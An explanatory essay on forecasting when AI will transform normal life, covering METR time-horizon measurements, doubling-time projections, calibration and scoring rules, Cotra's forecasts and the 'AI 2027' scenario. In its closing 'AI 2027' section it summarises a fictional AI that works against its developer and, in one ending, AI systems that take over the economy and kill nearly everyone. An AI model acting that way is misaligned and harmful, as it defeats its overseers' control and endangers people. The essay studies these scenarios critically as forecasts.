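In February 2026 the programmer Cam Pedersen applied the same kind of curve to AI. Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, calls the exercise "unhinged" and provides a countdown to the millisecond, but he describes his method properly. He collected five series: scores on the exam test MMLU, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the gaps between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in AI models without anyone having designed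 them. To each he fitted

x(t) = k/(t₀ − t) + c

and looked for the value of t₀ that fitted best.

Four of the five series had no best date. Their fit kept improving as he moved the singularity further into the future, because a hyperbola with a very distant singularity looks like a straight line. Only the count of papers on emergence had a best date, on a Tuesday in 2034. When he left that series out, the date jumped to the edge of whatever range he had set for the search. After a reader found that he had entered three of the MMLU scores wrongly, he corrected them. The date stayed the same to the millisecond because those scores had no influence on it.

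Pedersen acknowledges that the date comes from a single series and that the curve will eventually bend. Many things, including the use of a fashionable word in paper titles, grow faster and faster at first and then level off, and the early part of such a curve can look much like a hyperbola. He also computes a 95% confidence interval, but it can't account for the fact that he tried five series and kept the one that gave a date.

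He concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerates. Excitement may be accelerating, but his data don't support the claim that machines are improving at a constant rate. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they couldn't have approached infinity however fast the models improved. And he took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line in that series means exponential growth.

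### How METR measures a time horizon

Most arguments about when AI will change everything now rely on a data series from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works, which may be much less.

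METR starts by giving people with relevant experience a set of tasks in software and AI research, which in the original set ranged from one second to 16 hours, and timing those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task around eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. A model usually succeeds at nearly all the short tasks and few of the long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate,

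p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which is always shorter.

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, and estimated its 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours" and its 80% horizon as 3.1 hours. Those two points are enough to draw the whole curve, and if the curve held at higher success rates, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes. The curve is unlikely to be accurate at such extremes, but an employer who can't check the results will care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

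### The dates that follow

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the date at which it reaches a target is

start + D × log₂(target/current horizon)

where D is the doubling time. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, and a year is about 2,000 hours, or 7.0 doublings.

The doubling time depends on which models are included. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. After revising its tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Starting from 15 March 2026, these three doubling times give the following dates.

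| Target | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 50% success | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Work-year, 50% success | November 2027 | September 2028 | February 2030 |
| Work-month, 80% success | August 2027 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| Work-year, 80% success | June 2028 | July 2029 | June 2031 |

The dates in the table range from January 2027 to the middle of 2031, although every entry comes from the same organisation's measurements and the same arithmetic. A writer could therefore use the table to support either 2027 or 2030 as the year of upheaval. The targets of 167 and 2,000 hours are also convenient because people already count work in months and years, but nothing in the measurements makes either the right target for the end of normal life.

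METR has published one major update since then, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), which presented new results for public models. The update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Citing the technology news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

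If those second-hand figures are right, they fit the middle column best. A time horizon of 16 hours in March, doubling every 131 days, reaches a 40-hour week at the start of September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If the horizon then doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it reaches a work-month at 50% success in April 2027 and a work-year in May 2028. But METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so part of the apparent growth may come from the new tasks.

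### How well anyone knows the starting point

The 16-hour figure is a lower bound. METR warns that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then, because testers can't find where a model starts to fail without plenty of tasks that it fails. If the true figure in March was 32 hours, every 50% date in the table should be one doubling time earlier.

Measurements below that limit are also rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR called the measurement extremely noisy, and METR's David Rein said they really meant it. The top of that interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, so projected dates based on the two ends differ by 11 months at 89 days per doubling and by more than two years at 207 days.

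The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in the set it introduced in January, and had to estimate the rest. The best models' measured horizons now depend on these long tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that the people METR did time were a very small group drawn from its researchers' own circles. If they were unusually slow at the work, every horizon is too long. A constant error of this kind would shift the dates but not change the doubling time.

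*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. It measures how well the model does when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning, and puts the time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Adding hypothetical long tasks to the calculation cut one estimate from 150 minutes to 19. The same researchers had earlier extrapolated a trend and expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra seems to have done so about two years early, so a badly measured curve can also give a date that is too late.

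### Software tasks and other work

METR's tasks come from software and research, and a computer can mark all the original ones. Kwa and colleagues listed other ways in which they differ from real jobs: none involves working with or against others, few require sparing use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. Witkin is right that the hours on the graph don't represent all kinds of work, but he goes too far in concluding that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace office workers. Models that could do only four-minute programming tasks in 2023 and day-long ones in 2026 have clearly become more useful to software companies.

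*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, often with less reliable data. A shorter horizon in some field delays the date there by a fixed number of doublings. If the tasks models could handle in some kind of office work were only a fiftieth as long, the delay would be 5.6 doublings, or about 16 months at the fast rate and just over three years at the slow one.

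The November update included work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well when a program can check the answer but badly when nobody will know for months whether a decision was good.

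OpenAI has published figures from its own research work, which is closer to a real job than METR's tasks are. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, in October 2026 AI agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks without human help. That puts the 50% horizon somewhere near two and a quarter hours, compared with a work week on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses similar data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's graph and the forecasts that extend it greatly overstate what AI can do at work.

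He has a strong case about the level. His claim that growth is also much slower is harder to assess. It is about growth between June and October in the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time. At success rates nearer the middle, growth since March looks fast. Agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour tasks in March and did better than that on four- to eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Starting from two and a quarter hours in October 2026, it takes 9.8 doublings to reach a work-year. That would happen in March 2029 if each doubling takes 89 days, or in May 2032 if each takes 207.

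### If the pace changes

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. AI that helps with AI research could shorten it, just as von Foerster and colleagues expected more people to make population grow faster. If each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and the curve has a singularity. The table starts from 16 hours in March 2026 and a first doubling of 131 days.

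| Each doubling takes | Work-year, 50% success | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the one before | September 2028 | Never |
| 5% less time | May 2028 | May 2033 |
| 10% less time | January 2028 | October 2029 |
| 20% less time | August 2027 | December 2027 |

A difference of five percentage points hardly changes the middle column but moves the singularity by years. METR's measurements are probably too noisy to tell 5% from 10%, and they may not exclude zero. The blogger Zvi also warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can dramatically change when things happen. The choice matters in practice because the model behind the "AI 2027" forecast allowed for doublings that get shorter.

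An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because a system with finite abilities would have an infinite horizon by METR's definition if it outperformed skilled people on tasks of every length. This is a reason to take the possibility of shrinking doubling times seriously, but it doesn't show that they have started to shrink.

The best evidence that AI progress might have sped up comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. On 5 November 2026 they reported that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of test scores, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the company's best internal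 model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of the whole research effort, progress should have sped up much more than twofold. Employees may overrate the help, or their work may have to wait for things that AI doesn't speed up, such as long training runs.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that outsiders can't check the main finding because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version as commercially sensitive. Also, if the doubling time falls once from 131 days to 69 and stays there, the work-year moves forward to July 2027, but growth never reaches a singularity, because that would require the doubling time to keep falling.

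There is also reason to expect growth to slow. According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an online post about METR's January figures, horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but once it is a large part, it can't keep growing faster than the total. The post therefore forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. If growth fell back to threefold a year at the end of 2026, a model would reach the work-year at 50% success in September 2029, rather than in April 2028 as it would at the tenfold rate.

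### How one assumption moves a date

An earlier forecast shows the effect of changing one assumption. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would arrive. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, around 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation performed by all animals' nervous systems over evolution, around 10⁴¹. She then projected when somebody would be able and willing to pay for that much computation. Her median year was 2052, and in 2022 she revised it to 2040.

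One important assumption was how long a system has to act during training before it gets feedback on whether it did well. If feedback comes after a thousand seconds instead of one, each round of feedback takes about a thousand times as much computation. Cotra revised her forecast for several reasons, including a less demanding definition of "transformative" and more confidence that training with quick feedback would be enough.

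Suppose that the amount of computation developers can afford doubles every eighteen months. It would double eight times in twelve years, so an estimate of the requirement that is 256 times lower would account for the whole revision. Her anchors differed by a factor of 10¹⁷, so a relatively small change of opinion about a quantity nobody could measure would be enough to bring the date forward by twelve years.

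Cotra, who now works at METR, said in November 2026 that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Mother Jones also reports that she agreed on the urgent need for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Her dates have moved steadily closer, but the past revisions are no reason by themselves to expect another, because a forecaster who can already see where her estimate is heading should move it there at once.

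### From a capability to a changed life

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would give only the date of a capability, and firms can take years to change how they work after they get a new tool. A forecaster who expects social effects to follow a work-year horizon by two to ten years has to add that delay to the dates in the first METR table. The range of November 2027 to June 2031 then becomes November 2029 to June 2041. Most of the new range's width comes from the delay, which METR's graph doesn't measure.

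The delay could also be negative. Pedersen points out that companies have been cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do, before it can do it. American employers announced 1.1 million layoffs in 2025 and explicitly blamed AI for over 55,000, or about 5%. Some of those employers may have blamed AI because it made them look better than admitting that sales had fallen.

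## How would a calibrated forecaster state the timing?

A calibrated forecaster would give a probability for each year, and one more for the chance that the change comes later or never. The invented forecast below is dated December 2026. It covers when the first year that isn't normal will arrive, with no normal year after it, under the forecaster's own written definition of "normal".

| Year of the event | Probability | Total by the end of that year |
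|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 14% | 26% |
| 2029 | 11% | 37% |
| 2030 | 8% | 45% |
| 2031 | 6% | 51% |
| 2032 | 5% | 56% |
| 2033 to 2040 | 2.5% a year | 76% |
| Later or never | 24% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2028, and the median is 2031, when the total passes 50%. For 2026 to be the last normal year, the event has to come in 2027, so this forecaster gives the claim a 12% chance. She gives 2027 a slightly higher chance of being the last, 14%. Both figures assume that 2026 was normal. Anyone who agrees with Chua that the rules have already changed would need to add a row at the top of the table.

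She can't give a date for her 90th percentile, because her probabilities add up to only 76% by 2040 and she hasn't said how much of the remaining 24% is "never". If she gives "never" more than 10%, there is no year by which she is 90% sure the change will have come. Anyone who names such a year is therefore claiming, perhaps without noticing, that the chance of the change never coming is at most 10%.

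This forecaster gives the change a 45% chance of arriving within four years, far more than Davidson's prior for AGI, but no more than 14% in any single year. To put 50% on one year, she would have to believe she could date the change to within twelve months, when even the dates implied by METR's own doubling times are years apart. She can therefore expect upheaval soon and still think that any headline naming a particular year is probably wrong.

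A forecaster can also check her estimate by asking the question the other way round, starting from a probability and naming a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions a 2023 survey in which answers changed greatly depending on whether people gave a probability for a year or a year for a probability. If she has written 51% by 2031, but names 2035 as the year by which she is 50% sure, she hasn't yet settled on a forecast.

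### What readers make of "may" and "likely"

Writers often use words instead of numbers because numbers seem falsely precise, but readers then supply their own numbers, which vary widely. In 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

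The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Robert Newman tested this more systematically in 1967 by asking nearly 200 people to assign probabilities to common phrases. The average for "likely" was about 72%, but individual answers ranged from 25% to 99%. Answers for "possible", which is close in meaning to "may", ranged from 1% to 99%.

Defining probability words doesn't fully prevent readers from misinterpreting them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from the panel's reports to volunteers in 24 countries, and reported in 2014 that people read such terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought people's interpretations closer to the panel's definitions.

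The calibrated forecaster above, who puts the chance at 12%, could therefore agree with Little's statement that 2026 "may be" the last normal year. So could someone who was nearly sure of it, and no outcome would show that either was wrong to agree.

### Intervals that are too narrow

People who do give numbers tend to be too sure of them. In an experiment that Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa published in 1982, participants estimated quantities they didn't know exactly by giving ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value. About 20 of the 1,000 ranges should have missed the true value, but 426 did. Feedback helped, but later ranges were still much too narrow.

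Professionals also set their ranges too narrowly on questions in their own field. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey reported on more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market's return, collected from senior finance executives over ten years. The return fell within the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time. The 2008 crash would have surprised many careful people, but one bad year in ten can't explain a gap that large.

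I expect ranges for the date of an AI upheaval to be worse than finance executives' ranges for the market. The executives find out every year how the market did, while someone forecasting the end of normal life gets no feedback until it happens.

The yearly table can partly check an offhand estimate. Suppose the forecaster says she is 80% sure the change will come between 2028 and 2034, but her figures for those seven years add up to 49%. She has neglected 2027, the years after 2034 and the chance of "never", which are easy to forget when picturing how the event will unfold.

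Another remedy is to average forecasts made by different methods, which usually gives a wider spread than any one of them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes two estimates of how much effective computing power AI needs to automate coding, one based on the extra productivity that AI gives researchers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Its overall forecast is a weighted mixture of the results. Mixing widens the forecast only to the extent that the methods disagree, so it won't help much if they share a mistake.

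### Why the median recedes

Suppose 2027 and 2028 pass and life stays normal. The 26% that our forecaster gave to those years is gone, and she has to scale the other 74% up to 100%. Her new median is the year in which the running total of the original percentages, counted from 2029, reaches 37%, half of 74%. That total is 35% at the end of 2034 and 37.5% at the end of 2035, so the median is 2035. This is four years later than her old median, though she has changed her mind about nothing else.

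| If nothing has happened by the end of | Chance for the following year | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12% | 2031 |
| 2027 | 16% | 2032 |
| 2028 | 15% | 2035 |
| 2029 | 13% | 2037 |
| 2030 | 11% | 2039 |
| 2031 | 10% | 2040 |
| 2032 | 6% | After 2040, or never |

To a reader who sees only the last column, the forecaster would seem to be pushing back a failed prediction. After a quiet 2027, her median is a year later, but the middle column shows that her probability for the coming year has risen from 12% to 16%. She could truthfully say both that her date has slipped and that the next year is riskier than the last one was.

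This seems to clash with the principle that a forecaster who can see where her estimate is heading should move it there at once. But she can't see where it is heading, because the event might happen. Take her 51% chance that it comes by the end of 2031. There is a 12% chance that it comes in 2027, in which case the 51% becomes 100%. There is an 88% chance that 2027 is quiet, in which case it falls to 39/88, or about 44%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

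0.12 × 100% + 0.88 × 44.3% = 51%

so on average she expects no movement at all. What she should expect is a run of small slips towards later dates, and then possibly one very large jump the other way.

The simplest case is a constant hazard. If the event has a 10% chance every year, provided it hasn't happened yet, the chance of n quiet years is 0.9ⁿ. That falls to one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6

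and so the median is always 6.6 years away, in 2026 and still in 2046 if nothing has happened. The modal year is always the next one, since each later year is less likely by a tenth. Somebody with this view could write every December that the year now ending is the likeliest of all to be the last normal one. It would be an accurate statement of the view each time, at 10%, and without the 10% it would mislead nearly everyone who read it.

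### Honest updating and evasion

An honest forecaster's date can therefore recede, but so can an evasive writer's. A published table makes it possible to tell them apart, because anyone can work out how far the quiet years alone should have moved the forecast. If our forecaster gives a median of 2035 at the end of 2028, she has only accounted for those years. If she gives 2032, she must have found reasons to expect the change sooner, and if she gives 2045, reasons to expect it later. Either forecast may be right, but she should give readers her reasons.

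In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader asked why one part of the forecast had moved by only about six months while the median for full automation had moved by two years. According to the reply, the forecaster now expected faster progress, more acceleration from AI itself, and an earlier start to faster-than-exponential growth. Readers can dispute each of these reasons, which they couldn't do if they were given only a new date.

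Writers who evade a failed forecast usually name a new year with the same confidence as the old one, or change the event they predicted, so that "normal life will end" becomes "the seeds of the end are in place". How much the failures count against a writer depends on the confidence they stated. If someone is 90% sure of each coming year and is wrong three years running, that result had a 1 in 1,000 chance by their own figures. Three misses would have had a 73% chance if they had given each year 10%, and would need little explanation.

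Each quiet year is only weak evidence against a high hazard, but the evidence accumulates. Three quiet years favour a constant annual hazard of 2% over one of 10% by a factor of only 1.3, while twenty favour it by a factor of 5.5. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would then give the 10% figure about a 15% chance of being right. A forecaster who still holds to 10% after twenty quiet years needs evidence that the event has become more likely. Such evidence may well exist for AI, since the systems have improved so much, but she has to point to it rather than just repeat the old figure.

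### Grading with the logarithmic rule

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The logarithmic rule goes back to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. The score is

S = ln p

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who gave it 100% scores 0, and everybody else scores below zero.

Suppose a rival puts 90% on 2027 and 1% on each of the ten years after it.

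| Event comes in | Our forecaster's probability | Her score | The rival's probability | The rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | −2.12 | 90% | −0.11 |
| 2031 | 6% | −2.81 | 1% | −4.61 |

If the event comes in 2027, the rival wins by 2.01 points because he gave that year 7.5 times as much probability as she did. If it comes in 2031, she wins by 1.79 points because she gave that year six times as much as he did. The gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts, so scoring uses the same arithmetic as updating on evidence.

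The rival's probabilities for his eleven years add up to 100%, which leaves none for "later or never." If the change hasn't happened by 2038, he scores the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, and no later success can raise his average again. Many people find this too harsh, and some competitions use gentler rules for that reason. But the rule gives forecasters a strong motive to leave some probability for outcomes they think absurd.

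The rule also gives a forecaster her highest expected score only when she reports the probability she believes. Our forecaster believes the event has a 12% chance of coming in 2027. If she reports 12%, her expected score is −0.37. If she exaggerates to 50% to get attention, it falls to −0.69, and if she reports 2% to avoid looking foolish, it falls to −0.49.

She could also mix the two forecasts half and half, giving 51% to 2027 and 3.5% to 2031. She would score −0.67 if the event came in 2027 and −3.35 if it came in 2031. An even mixture never scores more than ln 2, about 0.69 points, below the better of the two forecasts, so it limits the loss for somebody who can't decide between two experts.

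### One outcome is not a record

If normal life does end in 2027, the rival's forecast will have been the better one for that event, but a single hit doesn't show that he is calibrated. Our forecaster, who gave it a 12% chance, could still be perfectly calibrated, because events with a 12% chance happen about one time in eight.

Even ten outcomes reveal little about a forecaster's calibration. Someone who always says 90% but is right only 70% of the time is badly overconfident, yet still has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. With fifty independent claims, the chance of reaching 90% is below one in a thousand, but forecasts of when normal life will end will never supply fifty independent outcomes.

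A forecaster can get round this by predicting things that will be settled sooner, such as test scores and company revenue. These predictions can build a track record within a year or two. They can also change the main forecast, if the forecaster says beforehand how. Suppose our forecaster thinks METR would have an 80% chance of measuring a work-month time horizon during 2027 if the event were coming in 2028 or 2029, and a 40% chance otherwise. If 2027 passes without the event, her table gives those two years a combined 28%. That rises to 44% if METR reports such a horizon and falls to 12% if it doesn't. Because she wrote this down beforehand, she can't decide afterwards that she had expected a disappointing result all along.

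Such predictions are more useful when people who expect different dates disagree about them. In the survey about 2025 that Epoch AI analysed, they mostly agreed, and those expecting earlier dates forecast the year's test results about as well as those expecting later ones. A good one-year record is evidence that someone follows the field closely, but so far it has helped little in judging whose date is right.

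A published average may also hide how unsure people are. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announced the next round of that survey, explains that the combined 2025 forecast was the median of each person's median. That is a sensible way to find the middle, but the result is the same whether every respondent was nearly certain or had hardly any idea.

Bets make people choose their numbers with more care. Suppose our forecaster gives a 26% chance that the event comes by the end of 2028, and a doubter gives 5%. She puts up £15, he puts up £85, and the winner takes the full £100. She gains £11 on average by her estimate, and he gains £10 by his, so both should be willing to bet. Outsiders learn that her probability is above 15% and his is below it, and that both were serious enough to stake money on their estimates.

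Someone who wins a bet that normal life will end may be unable to collect the money, or may no longer care about it. The usual solution is for the doubter to pay at once and the believer to pay back a larger sum later if nothing happens. This is in effect a loan to the believer, who should accept only if the terms are better than a bank's. Bets on revenue or test scores avoid this problem.

### Ajeya Cotra's percentiles for 2026

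Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast, provided a good example in her predictions for 2026, which she published in Planned Obsolescence around the start of that year. For several quantities she gave a median and the 20th and 80th percentiles, which means she saw a 60% chance that the result would fall between those two percentiles.

| At the end of 2026 | Latest value when she wrote | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
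|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon reported by METR | 4 h 49 min | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top issue | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists, in percentage points | +4.4 | −10 | +4 | +8 |

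Her ranges are wider on the side where she sees more risk. Revenue could be $190 billion above her median or $50 billion below it and still fall within her range, and her range for public opinion of AI extends much further down than up.

She began by grading her predictions for 2025. She had been too optimistic about nearly every test score and far too low on revenue, predicting about $17 billion when the result was $30.5 billion. Because she had kept the numbers, she could look for the cause. She too suspects that the survey's low starting figure contributed to the error. With a better one, her assumed growth rate would have given about $24 billion, which is still too low, but by much less.

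In the latest figures, OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that Anthropic's rate rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) attributes the $81 billion figure to the company's filing with the US securities regulator. The two companies' rates add up to $131 billion before counting xAI, which is about a fifth above Cotra's median and well inside her range.

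Her question, though, is about December's revenue multiplied by twelve, which those figures don't quite measure. OpenAI's measure adds income from current subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, and the two companies have historically calculated revenue in different ways, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) points out. From July to September, OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, a combined annual rate of $108 billion, which is almost exactly her median. But that rate is an average over a quarter when both were growing fast, so December's should be higher.

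The third company, xAI, is harder to count because Grok is now part of SpaceX, whose AI business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Most of that came from renting out computing capacity, including to Anthropic. Counting all of it would add about $30 billion to the annual total but would count some of Anthropic's revenue twice. Cotra couldn't have written a rule for this when she made the forecast. Even a careful question about three named companies can become ambiguous within a year. The grade here is the same with or without SpaceX's AI revenue, because both totals lie between $110 billion and $300 billion.

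One result inside a 60% range is weak evidence that Cotra is calibrated, but her range looks reasonable beside other people's forecasts. Hindustan Times also reports that OpenAI's November figure was nearly 20% below the company's own outlook for the quarter, though its managers had far better data than Cotra and were looking only months ahead. When a reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked for a forecast of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2026, the reply was that there was no confident answer. A forecaster who isn't confident can still give a wide range, like Cotra's.

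Giving exact figures also exposes mistakes. Cotra describes $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion. Readers can see that either the dollar figure or the multiple must be wrong, which they couldn't have seen from a phrase like "strong growth".

Her forecast of METR's time horizon may turn out too low. If the second-hand figure of about a work week for recent models is right, that is near her 80th percentile. She had warned that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours properly, and that the new tasks would change what the number means.

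She also listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five that it probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each. She chose them in pairs, expecting AI to be able to organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests but not a wedding for a hundred, for example, and to make a passable four-minute video but not a short film fit for a festival. At 80% confidence, she should expect one mistake in each list, and getting all ten right would suggest that she had been too cautious. She thought AI probably wouldn't be able to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics journal or conference could publish. An OpenAI model disproved the Erdős conjecture in May, so that may be one of her mistakes, depending on how strictly she reads "from scratch".

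Finally, she gave probabilities for events that would end normal life by almost anyone's definition. She put 10% on near-complete automation of AI research by the end of 2026, meaning the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave 5% to an AI that outdoes the world's best expert in every field, 2.5% to AI systems that could survive and multiply without people, and 0.5% to a permanent loss of control. In her account the later events mostly follow from the first, so the four probabilities aren't independent. She wrote that "most likely nothing too crazy" would happen by the end of the year, but that the world is utterly unprepared if something does.

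In the comments, a reader who doubts that the change is near offered to bet her up to $10,000, on terms that would benefit both of them given that she could also take out a loan. To agree on such a bet about timing, they would need her probabilities for 2027, 2028 and later years, but the post gives none beyond 31 December 2026.

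## What became of the year in the title "AI 2027"?

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published on 3 April 2025, is a story in dated chapters about how AI could overtake people at every kind of mental work. It never calls 2026 the last normal year, but a reader could easily get that idea from the title.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, recalls in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that he wrote the first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group, joined around mid-2024, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

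The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Until the end of 2026 its AI systems mostly get better at coding, which speeds up its research. In February 2027 China steals its best model, and the race between the two countries tightens. In March OpenBrain automates coding. By June it is making about a year's worth of progress in algorithms every month, and in September its newest system outdoes any human researcher but seems to be working against the company. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times* in October, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down.

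In the ending where the race continues, AI systems come to run the economy and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company switches to a safer kind of AI and people keep control. Lifland says the team tried to write a hopeful ending that didn't depend on a few months' delay being enough, but couldn't make one seem realistic.

The web edition, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, dates four milestones in the racing version.

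| Milestone | Date in the story |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best engineer's coding work, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all the mental work in AI research | August 2027 |
| AI researcher vastly better than the best human one | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence: much better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 |

The title refers to the year in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence. "AI 2027" says this nine-month progression could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slowest pace, superintelligence would arrive in December 2030 even if coding were automated on schedule.

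Ordinary life changes on a different schedule. In the story's late 2026, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil and 10,000 people protest in Washington. But in Alexander's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, most of the economy isn't automated until about 2029. Even if every date in the story came true, many people could still look back on the first half of 2027 as fairly normal.

### The authors' own dates

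When the team started writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median year. By February 2025 he had moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument about the size of the gap between good test scores and real work. The story kept its original date, and Lifland says that shifting the plot by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. In a post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander adds that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year.

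| | 2027 as a likely year | Median at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | His modal year | 2028 for AGI |
| Lifland | At or near his modal year | 2030 for a superhuman coder, 2031 for AGI |
| Alexander and the rest of the team | At or near the modal year for nearly all | Later 2020s or early 2030s |

AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028, so even he thought it would probably not arrive by the end of 2027. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a four in five chance that events would move more slowly.

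AI 2027 includes some specific events that its authors thought improbable, because a detailed story made up only of the likeliest event at each step would leave out too many surprises. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something wild happens. A writer who always chose the likelier outcome would describe five years without a single wild event, but the chance of that is only about 16%. Lifland recalls giving the goals they chose for their fictional AI a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

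### The curve behind the date

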